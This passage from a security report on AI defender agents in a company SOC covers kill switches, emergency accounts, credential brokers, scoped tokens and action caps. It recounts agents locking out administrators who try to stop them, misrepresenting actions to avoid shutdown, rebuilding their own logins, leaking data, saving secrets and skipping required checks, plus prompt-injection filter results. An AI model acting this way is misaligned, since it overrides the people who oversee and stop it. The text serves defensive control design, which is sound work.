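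The agent therefore has to survive on a computer that the enemy may partly control. Kott and colleagues expect enemy malware to look for the agent and try to destroy it. They propose that the agent protect itself mainly through stealth, keeping itself and its actions as hard to detect as possible and using deception and camouflage. It should also learn on its own, because the malware keeps changing. No agent with all these abilities existed when they wrote.

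Kott and colleagues want people to stay in control where possible. A remote controller, which could be a person or an automated command system, should be able to observe everything the agent does, change its actions and update its software. But they accept that this will often be impossible, and then the agent has to plan and act alone. They also accept that the agent may break the computer it is defending or destroy important data. They think the military has to weigh that risk against the deaths and destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing.

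One of their limits would also be useful in a company. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it runs, and only under rules of engagement. A bad decision could still be disastrous on a drone, but the agent could not repeat it on every drone in the fleet. A company's agent that works through a management console is not naturally limited to one computer.

Stealth transfers less well. The company could hide its agent from ordinary users, but an intruder with an administrator's account could still see it. Hiding the agent from administrators too would leave the company unable to find and stop it.

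The two settings also call for different behavior when the agent loses contact with its owner. AICA has to keep working when its radio link fails, because otherwise the enemy could stop it by jamming the radio. A company's agent could be more cautious. For example, it could leave existing containment in place and continue to isolate laptops, but take no new action against accounts or servers until someone restored the connection.

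### An emergency shutdown that looks like an intrusion

In a company, the connection may be working perfectly and the agent may still prevent its owner from using it. Suppose the example company has read about Stryker and lets its agent disable any administrator who starts wiping machines or switching off security software. Then one night:

1. At 2:00 a.m., the vendor updates the agent's model. The new version mistakes the payroll program for malware and starts isolating the laptops that run it. The limit of five workstations per incident doesn't help, because the agent opens a new incident for every few laptops.
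2. At 2:20, an analyst phones an administrator, who logs on from home with a domain administrator account.
3. The administrator opens the console, turns off tamper protection and starts removing the agent's permissions.
4. The agent reads the records of this. A powerful account has logged on at an odd hour from an unfamiliar address and is dismantling the company's defenses, which is what ransomware gangs do just before they encrypt files. The agent disables the account, ends its sessions and isolates the administrator's laptop.
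5. A second administrator tries the same thing and loses access in the same way.

By 2:30, nobody on duty can sign in to the console, and laptops are still going offline.

The agent might do this even if it reasons well, as the earlier threshold for isolating a machine shows. Suppose four out of five such shutdowns are genuine, so the probability of an intruder is 20%. If disabling an intruder's account avoids a $1,000,000 loss and locking out an administrator for a night costs $50,000, the threshold is about 5%, so the agent should disable the account.

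But $50,000 is the wrong cost to use, because a genuine shutdown means the agent is malfunctioning, and blocking it lets the malfunction continue. If that costs the company $5,000,000, the threshold rises to 83% and the agent should leave the account alone. The agent can't be relied on to make this correction, because by its own assessment its isolations are right and stopping them would only help an attacker. The company has to make the decision in advance and enforce it outside the agent.

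The agent in this example isn't trying to protect itself, but an agent could. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an AI agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. A company should therefore not accept the agent's own report that it has stopped. The paper also gives the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart.

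### Emergency accounts the agent cannot disable

The administrators needed an account that the agent could not disable. Many companies already keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for times when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft recommends having at least two that exist only in its cloud directory, so that a problem in the company's own Active Directory doesn't lock administrators out. The example company would also need one in Active Directory, because its domain controllers depend on it.

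The agent's permissions should prevent it from changing the emergency accounts, because it might misread an instruction to leave them alone or decide that an emergency justified ignoring it. Active Directory's protection of administrators' accounts gets in the way when the agent needs to disable the backup account, but it is useful here because it can stop a sensor with a narrow service account from disabling the emergency account. It does not restrain a sensor that runs as LocalSystem on a domain controller. In that case, the program that carries out the agent's requests has to refuse any request about the emergency accounts, and the agent must not be able to edit the program's list of exceptions.

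A vendor's exclusion list may leave gaps, as Microsoft's does for custom detections. The only way to be sure an emergency account is protected is to have the agent try to disable it during a drill.

The administrators also need a machine to work from. In the example, the agent disabled the account and isolated the laptop, so a working password would not have been enough. The company could keep one laptop outside the agent's device groups and reserve it for such emergencies.

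An administrator account that the agent can't disable is a very attractive target for intruders. The company can lock the sign-in keys in a safe and have every logon set off an alarm on several people's phones. There would be few false alarms, since nobody should use the account in a normal month. The agent could also send the alarm, as long as people decided what to do next. This would be slower than letting the agent disable the account, and the delay could give a thief who had the keys more time to do damage. It still seems the better choice, because stealing keys from a safe is much harder than tricking an agent that regularly reads text written by attackers.

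### Stopping the agent without its cooperation

Other industries have long experience with emergency stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. These systems usually have their own sensors and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't also disable the emergency stop.

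The company can apply the same principle by stopping its agent through something the agent doesn't run or control. Several methods are available:

| How to stop the agent | What has to work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop | The agent | Everything, if the agent is faulty or an attacker controls it |
| Switch it off in the management console | The console and an administrator account | Commands already waiting in a queue |
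| Disable the agent's own account | The identity service and an emergency account | Access through tokens already issued |
| Block its connection to the language model | The network gateway or the model's provider | Scripts and playbooks that need no model |
| Shut down its server | Access to the server | Queued commands and any copies of the agent elsewhere |

Disabling the agent's account is probably the best first step to stop it, because this removes the agent's authority whatever the software is doing. It also works when the agent runs in a vendor's cloud and the company can't reach the server. But it takes effect quickly only if other systems keep checking the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check them only once, at startup, because an attacker can exploit the outdated approval later. An agent that the company had tried to stop could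 also keep working under an outdated approval.

Vendors have begun to sell kill switches. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced one in November that gives customers quick control over access to AI models, and plans to add coordinated containment of agents across its Falcon platform. This may be useful for stopping an AI assistant in the sales department, but it is less reassuring for a defender agent that works through Falcon, because a single fault or stolen console account could affect both the agent and its off switch. A customer with such an agent should have another way to stop it.

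Halting a refinery's chemical process usually makes the plant safer, but halting a network's defense during an attack may help the attacker. The company can reduce this danger by stopping only the agent's actions. The endpoint sensors would keep recording and resisting tampering, and analysts could still isolate machines by hand. An intruder who triggered the stop would gain time but would still be visible. It is therefore reasonable to let any analyst on the night shift stop the agent, while still requiring a token from the console to remove the sensors.

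### Undoing containment while the agent is off

Stopping the agent does not reconnect the laptops it has isolated. If it had isolated 300 by 2:30, someone would have to release them without being able to ask the agent why it isolated each one. The list of actions and the evidence for them therefore have to be in the console or another system that people can use without the agent.

Some of the agent's commands may still be pending when it is stopped. Defender keeps retrying commands sent to offline laptops, so an employee could open a laptop on Thursday and lose the connection because of a command that a faulty agent gave on Tuesday. Stopping the agent properly therefore includes canceling its pending commands.

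A time limit on automatic isolation would release a machine even if nobody got around to it. Disabling an account has no such limit, so administrators could stay locked out indefinitely. A company could have a separate program re-enable an administrator's account after an hour unless a second person confirmed the agent's decision. That program would need permission to enable administrator accounts, so the company would have to protect it as strictly as a domain controller.

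Automatic expiry also lets an intruder wait out an isolation. Suppose the agent had caught a real attacker on one of the 300 laptops. If every isolation ended an hour after the agent stopped, the attacker could stop the agent, wait an hour and carry on. A day is a better default for laptops because it gives analysts time to look for the real intrusion among the mistaken isolations. A person should probably have to release a server from isolation if there is strong evidence of an intrusion.

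### What US agencies advised in October 2026

In October 2026, after AI models from several companies had escaped from tests and entered real organizations' systems, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, from preparation to public reporting. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

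The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though it says the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. But in its announcement, NSA (2026) urged every organization that uses such systems to adopt the practices, which it called particularly crucial for network defenders.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, including those that keep the agent within its task or ensure human oversight. The administrator lockout in the example would probably count if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, but not if an attacker caused it through prompt injection, because the agencies treat that action as instructed. NSA's announcement uses a looser definition, actions outside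 the user's intent, that seems to cover both cases. The analyst is unlikely to know at 2:30 in the morning which case it is, so the same method of stopping the agent has to work for both.

The agencies advise organizations to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", to write a policy for responding to particular scenarios, and to enforce it automatically. For the example company, this could mean a separate program that suspends the agent's account if it touches an emergency account or isolates more than 20 machines in an hour. An attacker could try to trigger the suspension by staging intrusions, so the program should also call an analyst. The agencies also recommend drills. They tell organizations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is another reason to protect emergency accounts with permissions as well as instructions.

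The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning systems that the organization discards after each task. This suits a test laboratory better than a SOC, where a defender agent has to work all year and remember earlier intrusions. Restricting the agent's network access to an approved list is easier to adopt, since the agent mostly needs to reach the console, the logs and its language model.

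Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for "shut down policies" on when to take a model or test offline. It recommends that executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has explained the risks to them. That seems right for restarting a defender agent, because a mistaken restart could repeat the incident. But it would be a bad rule for stopping one, because another 100 laptops might go offline while an analyst tries to wake an executive.

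The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress that leading AI companies do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read. A company with one defender agent has an easier job because it can have a person review every decision to disable an administrator account, even if nobody can read all the logs behind it.

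It is less clear who should act when the agent comes from a vendor and runs on another company's model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May workshop, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Until then, the example company would need to settle in its contract whether the vendor must answer a call at 2:20 a.m. and whether the vendor can withdraw a faulty model for one customer.

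## How the access can be narrowed

Narrowing the agent's access limits how much damage it can do, if it is faulty or hijacked, before someone switches it off. Every way of narrowing access has a drawback, usually a delay or some intrusions the agent can no longer stop. Each also leaves powerful access somewhere, often in a different program.

### Separate accounts for reading and acting

The example company could give its defender agent two accounts, one that can search the SIEM's logs but change nothing, and another that can isolate laptops and disable accounts but can't read logs or mail. An attacker who steals only one of them can study the network or disrupt it, but not both.

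Splitting the access between two accounts works best if a different program uses each one. If one language model uses both, text that an attacker plants in a log can still influence what the model does with the second account. With two programs, the one that reads the logs can send the other a short report with fixed fields, such as the machine's name and the type of alert. The report is unlikely to carry a hidden command, but it can still contain false evidence. The handover also takes time, and the second program can't look up anything the report leaves out.

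Microsoft offers a version of this separation in Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that finds and fixes faults in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, the default level is "Reader", and customers can move the agent to "Privileged" once they trust it. Even at the Reader level, Microsoft's *security overview* explains, an agent that lacks a permission can ask a user to approve the action and then carry it out with that user's credentials. The agent doesn't keep the credentials, but if the user is an administrator, approving with one click gives the agent administrator permissions for that action.

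### When several agents share the work

Dividing the work among agents may lead each one to leave the overall result to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

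With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and about one and five points with the two least capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a model's results on one task don't reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

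The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. That advantage shrank to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the results of the news task less well.

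Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent responsible for the whole system's safety.

A SOC could easily have the same trouble, although none of these tasks involved defending a network and all the models were Anthropic's. For example, one agent reads the logs, another decides to disable the backup account, and a third sends the command and receives a success message. Ten minutes later, a company script turns the account back on, and nobody is assigned to check for that. Making one agent responsible for the incident would help. In the experiment, however, the responsible agent could change any file in the project, which is the kind of broad authority separate accounts are meant to prevent. A company could instead try giving the responsible agent every record of the incident and a way to call an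 analyst, but no extra power to act.

### Credentials for a single task

The company can also replace the agent's standing credential with one that works for a single task. When the agent opens a case about the sales laptop, a credential service issues a token that lets the agent isolate only that laptop and expires after 15 minutes. A token stolen the next day would no longer work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity.

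Current practice is often far from this. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI agents to tools, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much narrow tokens help when a model obeys planted instructions. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. For instance, a user might ask the model to summarize a file, while the planted instruction is to delete it. The test recorded each model's next request once and then submitted that same request with different kinds of token, so any difference in the outcome came from the token, not from chance in the model's choices.

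The service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with a broad token, depending on the model, and in none with tokens limited to the task. The models were just as easy to fool with the limited tokens, but the service refused their harmful requests. The service never refused a request that the task allowed. Most checks added no noticeable delay, although sending each request to a separate policy program raised the typical time from about 2 milliseconds to between 14 and 24.

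The zero is less impressive because Hagverdiyev supplied the list of permitted actions for every task. In a real intrusion, a person or a program has to write that list during the attack.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software can narrow an agent's access based on a description of its task. The test used 600 office tasks at a fictional company and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Compared with granting every permission, weighted exposure fell by 27.9% when each department had only the permissions its staff might need, and by 84.4% when a small language model also predicted the permissions for each task.

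But the small model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary permissions more often. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which was to withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks.

A missing permission delays an office task, but during an intrusion it may give the attacker time to reach another machine. The task description comes from an alert, so the attacker may have influenced it, and Noyan warns that the model will grant too much if someone has tampered with the description. A fixed table that links each type of alert to a few permissions would probably suit a defender agent better. The company could test the table on past incidents using the method in *Ajar* (2026), which presents a defense with both necessary and unnecessary requests and measures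 how often it answers correctly.

The credential service can issue a token for any machine, so it belongs in Tier 0. An attacker who can trigger alerts on many laptops may also make the service issue many narrow tokens, one after another.

### A broker that holds the real credential

The agent can work through a broker, a separate program that holds the console credential so that the agent never has it. The agent sends the broker a request in a fixed format, such as "isolate host SALES-14". The broker checks the request and uses the credential to pass the command to the console. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credential and can make only the requests the format allows.

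*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) recommends that such a program give the same answer every time it refuses a request, because varied answers would help an attacker learn what it allows. It also acknowledges that this design reduces but does not eliminate the risk of credential theft. A broker adds some delay. In speed tests in *CapSeal* (2026), using a credential directly was fastest, and the paper's own broker was the fastest of the systems that kept the credential away from the agent.

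Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a broker for a SOC. Their language model can request only six actions:

- block an address
- kill a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user
- run a script that the central manager has prepared

The model supplies the target, such as an address or a process number. The manager checks that the target has the right form, inserts it into a prepared command and sends the command to the machine. Software on the machine runs only approved programs and rejects suspicious characters. The manager also limits how many commands it sends in each batch and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

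A filter checks inputs for planted instructions before they reach the model. The model alone recognized 25.0% of 200 hostile inputs, and the filter raised this to 94.5% while wrongly blocking one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable for containment. A faster version that first screened each input with a smaller model caught only 58.0%. The hostile inputs came from general collections of harmful prompts, not from the false diagnoses that fooled agents repairing software, so a careful attacker would probably get past the filter more often.

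Koutidis and colleagues then staged three attacks, and the model requested 41 actions in response. In the first, it made 36 correct requests to block the attacker's address. In the second, it requested to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field, so the manager's check would have rejected the command. In the third, the attacker was using a stolen account, but the model made four requests to block the attacker's address and none to disable the account. All 41 actions were waiting for manual approval, and none ran.

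The four misdirected requests show that a broker can reject badly formed commands but can't easily detect when a valid command is the wrong one. Koutidis and colleagues count these requests as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list, but the stolen account would still have worked from another address. If the agent made the same mistake with the backup account, the attacker would keep the rights of a domain administrator.

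A broker still concentrates privilege, but in simpler software. This is an improvement because programmers can read and test a short program with six commands far more thoroughly than a language model. But the design assumes that nobody has compromised the manager. An attacker who compromised it could send commands to every machine, so the company has to guard the broker as strictly as the console. The company also gives up some coverage, because the six actions can't patch a machine or reverse a harmful configuration change.

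### How Microsoft contains Azure SRE Agent

An agent that writes and runs its own code is harder to restrict. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes four mistakes, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign Azure SRE Agent.

- When its access to the code-sharing site GitHub expired, the agent read its own control software, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials for later.
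- The agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded a test image to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar case had once been safe.

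In the new design, the agent's code runs in its own small virtual machine, where it can't reach the control software and can connect only to approved destinations. Programs there receive a placeholder instead of a credential. When a program makes a request, a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination.

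These controls address the first two mistakes. For the third, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The fourth is harder to address because the agent had permission to shut down the machine and made a bad decision. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires a person's approval before it changes anything, and doesn't let it delete. The company is building a separate program to assess each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without approval.

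That approval rule matters because, according to Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, the agent can do anything available through Azure's command-line tool. The product also has an autonomous mode, in which the agent uses its own identity without asking for approval. The customer then depends on having given that identity narrow permissions.

Microsoft's documentation goes too far in calling credential theft "structurally impossible" in this design, since the company's engineers were still finding ways around their controls. In one case, an action they had blocked through one tool remained possible through another. They give no figures for how often the controls prevent a mistake.

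The example company could still borrow the idea of checking evidence outside the agent. Before disabling the backup account, the broker could search the domain controllers' logs for a successful logon from the wrong machine. The backups could then keep running even if the agent was wrong about the intrusion.

### Protected machines, caps and expiry

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses the term "action envelope" for the reversible actions that an accountable person approves in advance. A company can set its boundaries with a list of protected machines, a cap on how many actions are in force at once, and time limits.

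The protected list would include the two domain controllers, the production database server, and the emergency laptop and accounts. The broker would refuse any request that names one of them. The defender would therefore lose coverage where an intruder can do the most harm.

The broker must also refuse actions that would indirectly have the same result, such as isolating the server that hosts a virtual domain controller or shutting down the controller's switch port.

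A cap on how many machines the agent can isolate limits the damage from repeated mistakes. The broker should count isolations across the whole company, not per incident. But a real attack can require more isolations than the cap allows. If ransomware starts on 50 laptops at once, an agent that may isolate five has to leave the other 45 connected until an analyst raises the limit.

Automatic expiry releases forgotten machines but lets an attacker wait out an isolation. It can also weaken a cap on simultaneous isolations. If the agent may isolate five laptops at a time and each isolation lasts an hour, it can still disrupt 120 different laptops in a day, so the company also needs a daily limit.

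### Putting a number on the cap

Empowerment is one way to measure how much power a cap removes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to what it later senses. In symbols, with *A* for the agent's actions and *S* for what it senses afterward:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*) = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

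The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once its actions are known.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) work out empowerment when every action has one definite result. Knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result.

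In the example network, let the state be the console's list of isolated machines, and assume that every command works. Each of the 1,000 machines is either connected or isolated, so an agent with no restrictions and enough time can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which gives it an empowerment of 1,000 bits.

With a cap of five at once, the agent can isolate any set of zero to five machines. The number of such sets is

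C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 5) ≈ 8.29 trillion,

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* machines from 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 42.9, so the cap reduces empowerment from 1,000 bits to about 43.

The table adds a protected list containing the two domain controllers and the database server.

| Restriction | Reachable states | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
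| Protected list only | 2⁹⁹⁷ | 997 bits |
| Cap of five only | 8.29 trillion | 42.9 bits |
| Cap of five and protected list | 8.17 trillion | 42.9 bits |

The protected list may matter more than the cap, even though it removes only three bits on its own and about 0.02 bits when the company already has the cap. Under the cap alone, two of the five isolated machines could be the domain controllers, and isolating both would interrupt logons across the company. Only about one in 50,000 of the permitted states has both controllers isolated, but an attacker who controls the agent would choose one of those.

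Empowerment doesn't capture this because, as Klyubin and colleagues intended, it counts outcomes without regard to how much they matter. In their example, an animal in total darkness has more empowerment if it can produce a flash and see it, whether or not the flash is useful.

The result also depends on what the agent can sense and on the period measured. An agent that could isolate every machine but never see the effect would have zero empowerment, yet it could still shut down the company. An agent that may isolate five machines per hour has about 43 bits of empowerment over one hour but about 525 over a day, if nobody reconnects the machines. A company can use the measure to compare caps on similar laptops, but not to decide which machines to protect.

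### Approval by a second person

For the most dangerous actions, the broker can wait for a person's approval. For Tier 0 actions, it can require approval from two people with separate accounts, so that one stolen account isn't enough. The agent must not be able to create or change those accounts.

A second approver adds less protection if both people read the same summary. Suppose each analyst wrongly approves 20% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%, but if they rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, both could approve close to 20%. The broker should therefore show them the original records. Reaching two people also takes time, and at night it could take longer than the attack.

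Software can check a plan before anyone reviews it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each proposed a response to every incident, choosing from five actions. Two of the actions, isolating a machine and restoring one, required approval under the policy. The models wrote one set of plans without seeing the policy and another with it in their instructions.

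| Model | Plans that broke policy, without the policy text | With the policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Stating the rules helped one model slightly and made the other much worse, which is strong evidence against relying on instructions to keep an agent within its authority. A simple program that applied the same rules to the finished plans removed all 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations).

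Barbieri and colleagues report that removing these actions never made a plan miss something the human analysts had done. This evidence is limited because the records of the analysts' work contained no restorations, so removing one could not have counted as a miss. Other rules, such as collecting evidence before restoring a machine, never applied in these incidents. The program also checked the plans without carrying them out, so their effects on the network are unknown. In a live SOC, sending an unapproved isolation to an analyst would be safer than deleting it from the plan, because the isolation might be right.

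Approval is easier to sustain if people see only the requests that need them. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, send high-impact plans to analysts and let the rest proceed, starting with a dry run. They score each action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. In their demonstration, isolating a finance workstation scored highest, ahead of disabling the user's account. But the weights are a matter of judgment, and the demonstration used an artificial network of 50 machines.

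### Work that resists narrowing

All these methods work best when the company can say in advance what the agent will need to do, but it often can't predict what an investigation will require. If the agent had to ask for each new source of logs, it could follow the attacker only as fast as someone granted its requests. The company may have to accept broad read access and concentrate on hiding passwords and private messages from the agent.

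Some investigations also need tools that nobody listed beforehand. The agent might have to write a script to examine an unfamiliar program on the laptop, and running it there would require a remote shell. The company could instead copy the laptop's disk to a sealed virtual machine, much like the one Microsoft uses, and let the agent run any code on the copy, where a mistake can't harm the network. However, copying a disk takes time, and the copy doesn't include what was in the laptop's memory unless someone captured that too.

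Evicting an intruder from a compromised directory is the hardest case. The intruder may have created hidden accounts, altered Group Policies, or given an ordinary user the right to reset administrators' passwords. They may also have copied the krbtgt account's key, which domain controllers use to protect logon tickets. That would let them forge tickets for anyone.

A broker could offer a few of the repairs as fixed commands. One could replace the krbtgt key, which administrators normally do by resetting that account's password twice, because the controllers still accept the previous key after a single reset. But the other changes could be anywhere in the directory, and a broker that can alter any permission on any account has the power of a domain administrator. Requiring approval for each change would keep people in control, but they would have to understand hundreds of changes well enough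 to approve them.

The compromise may also undermine the controls. If the broker uses Active Directory to identify the agent and the people who approve its requests, an intruder who controls the directory can impersonate any of them. The company should keep the broker and its approvers' accounts outside the directory they protect.
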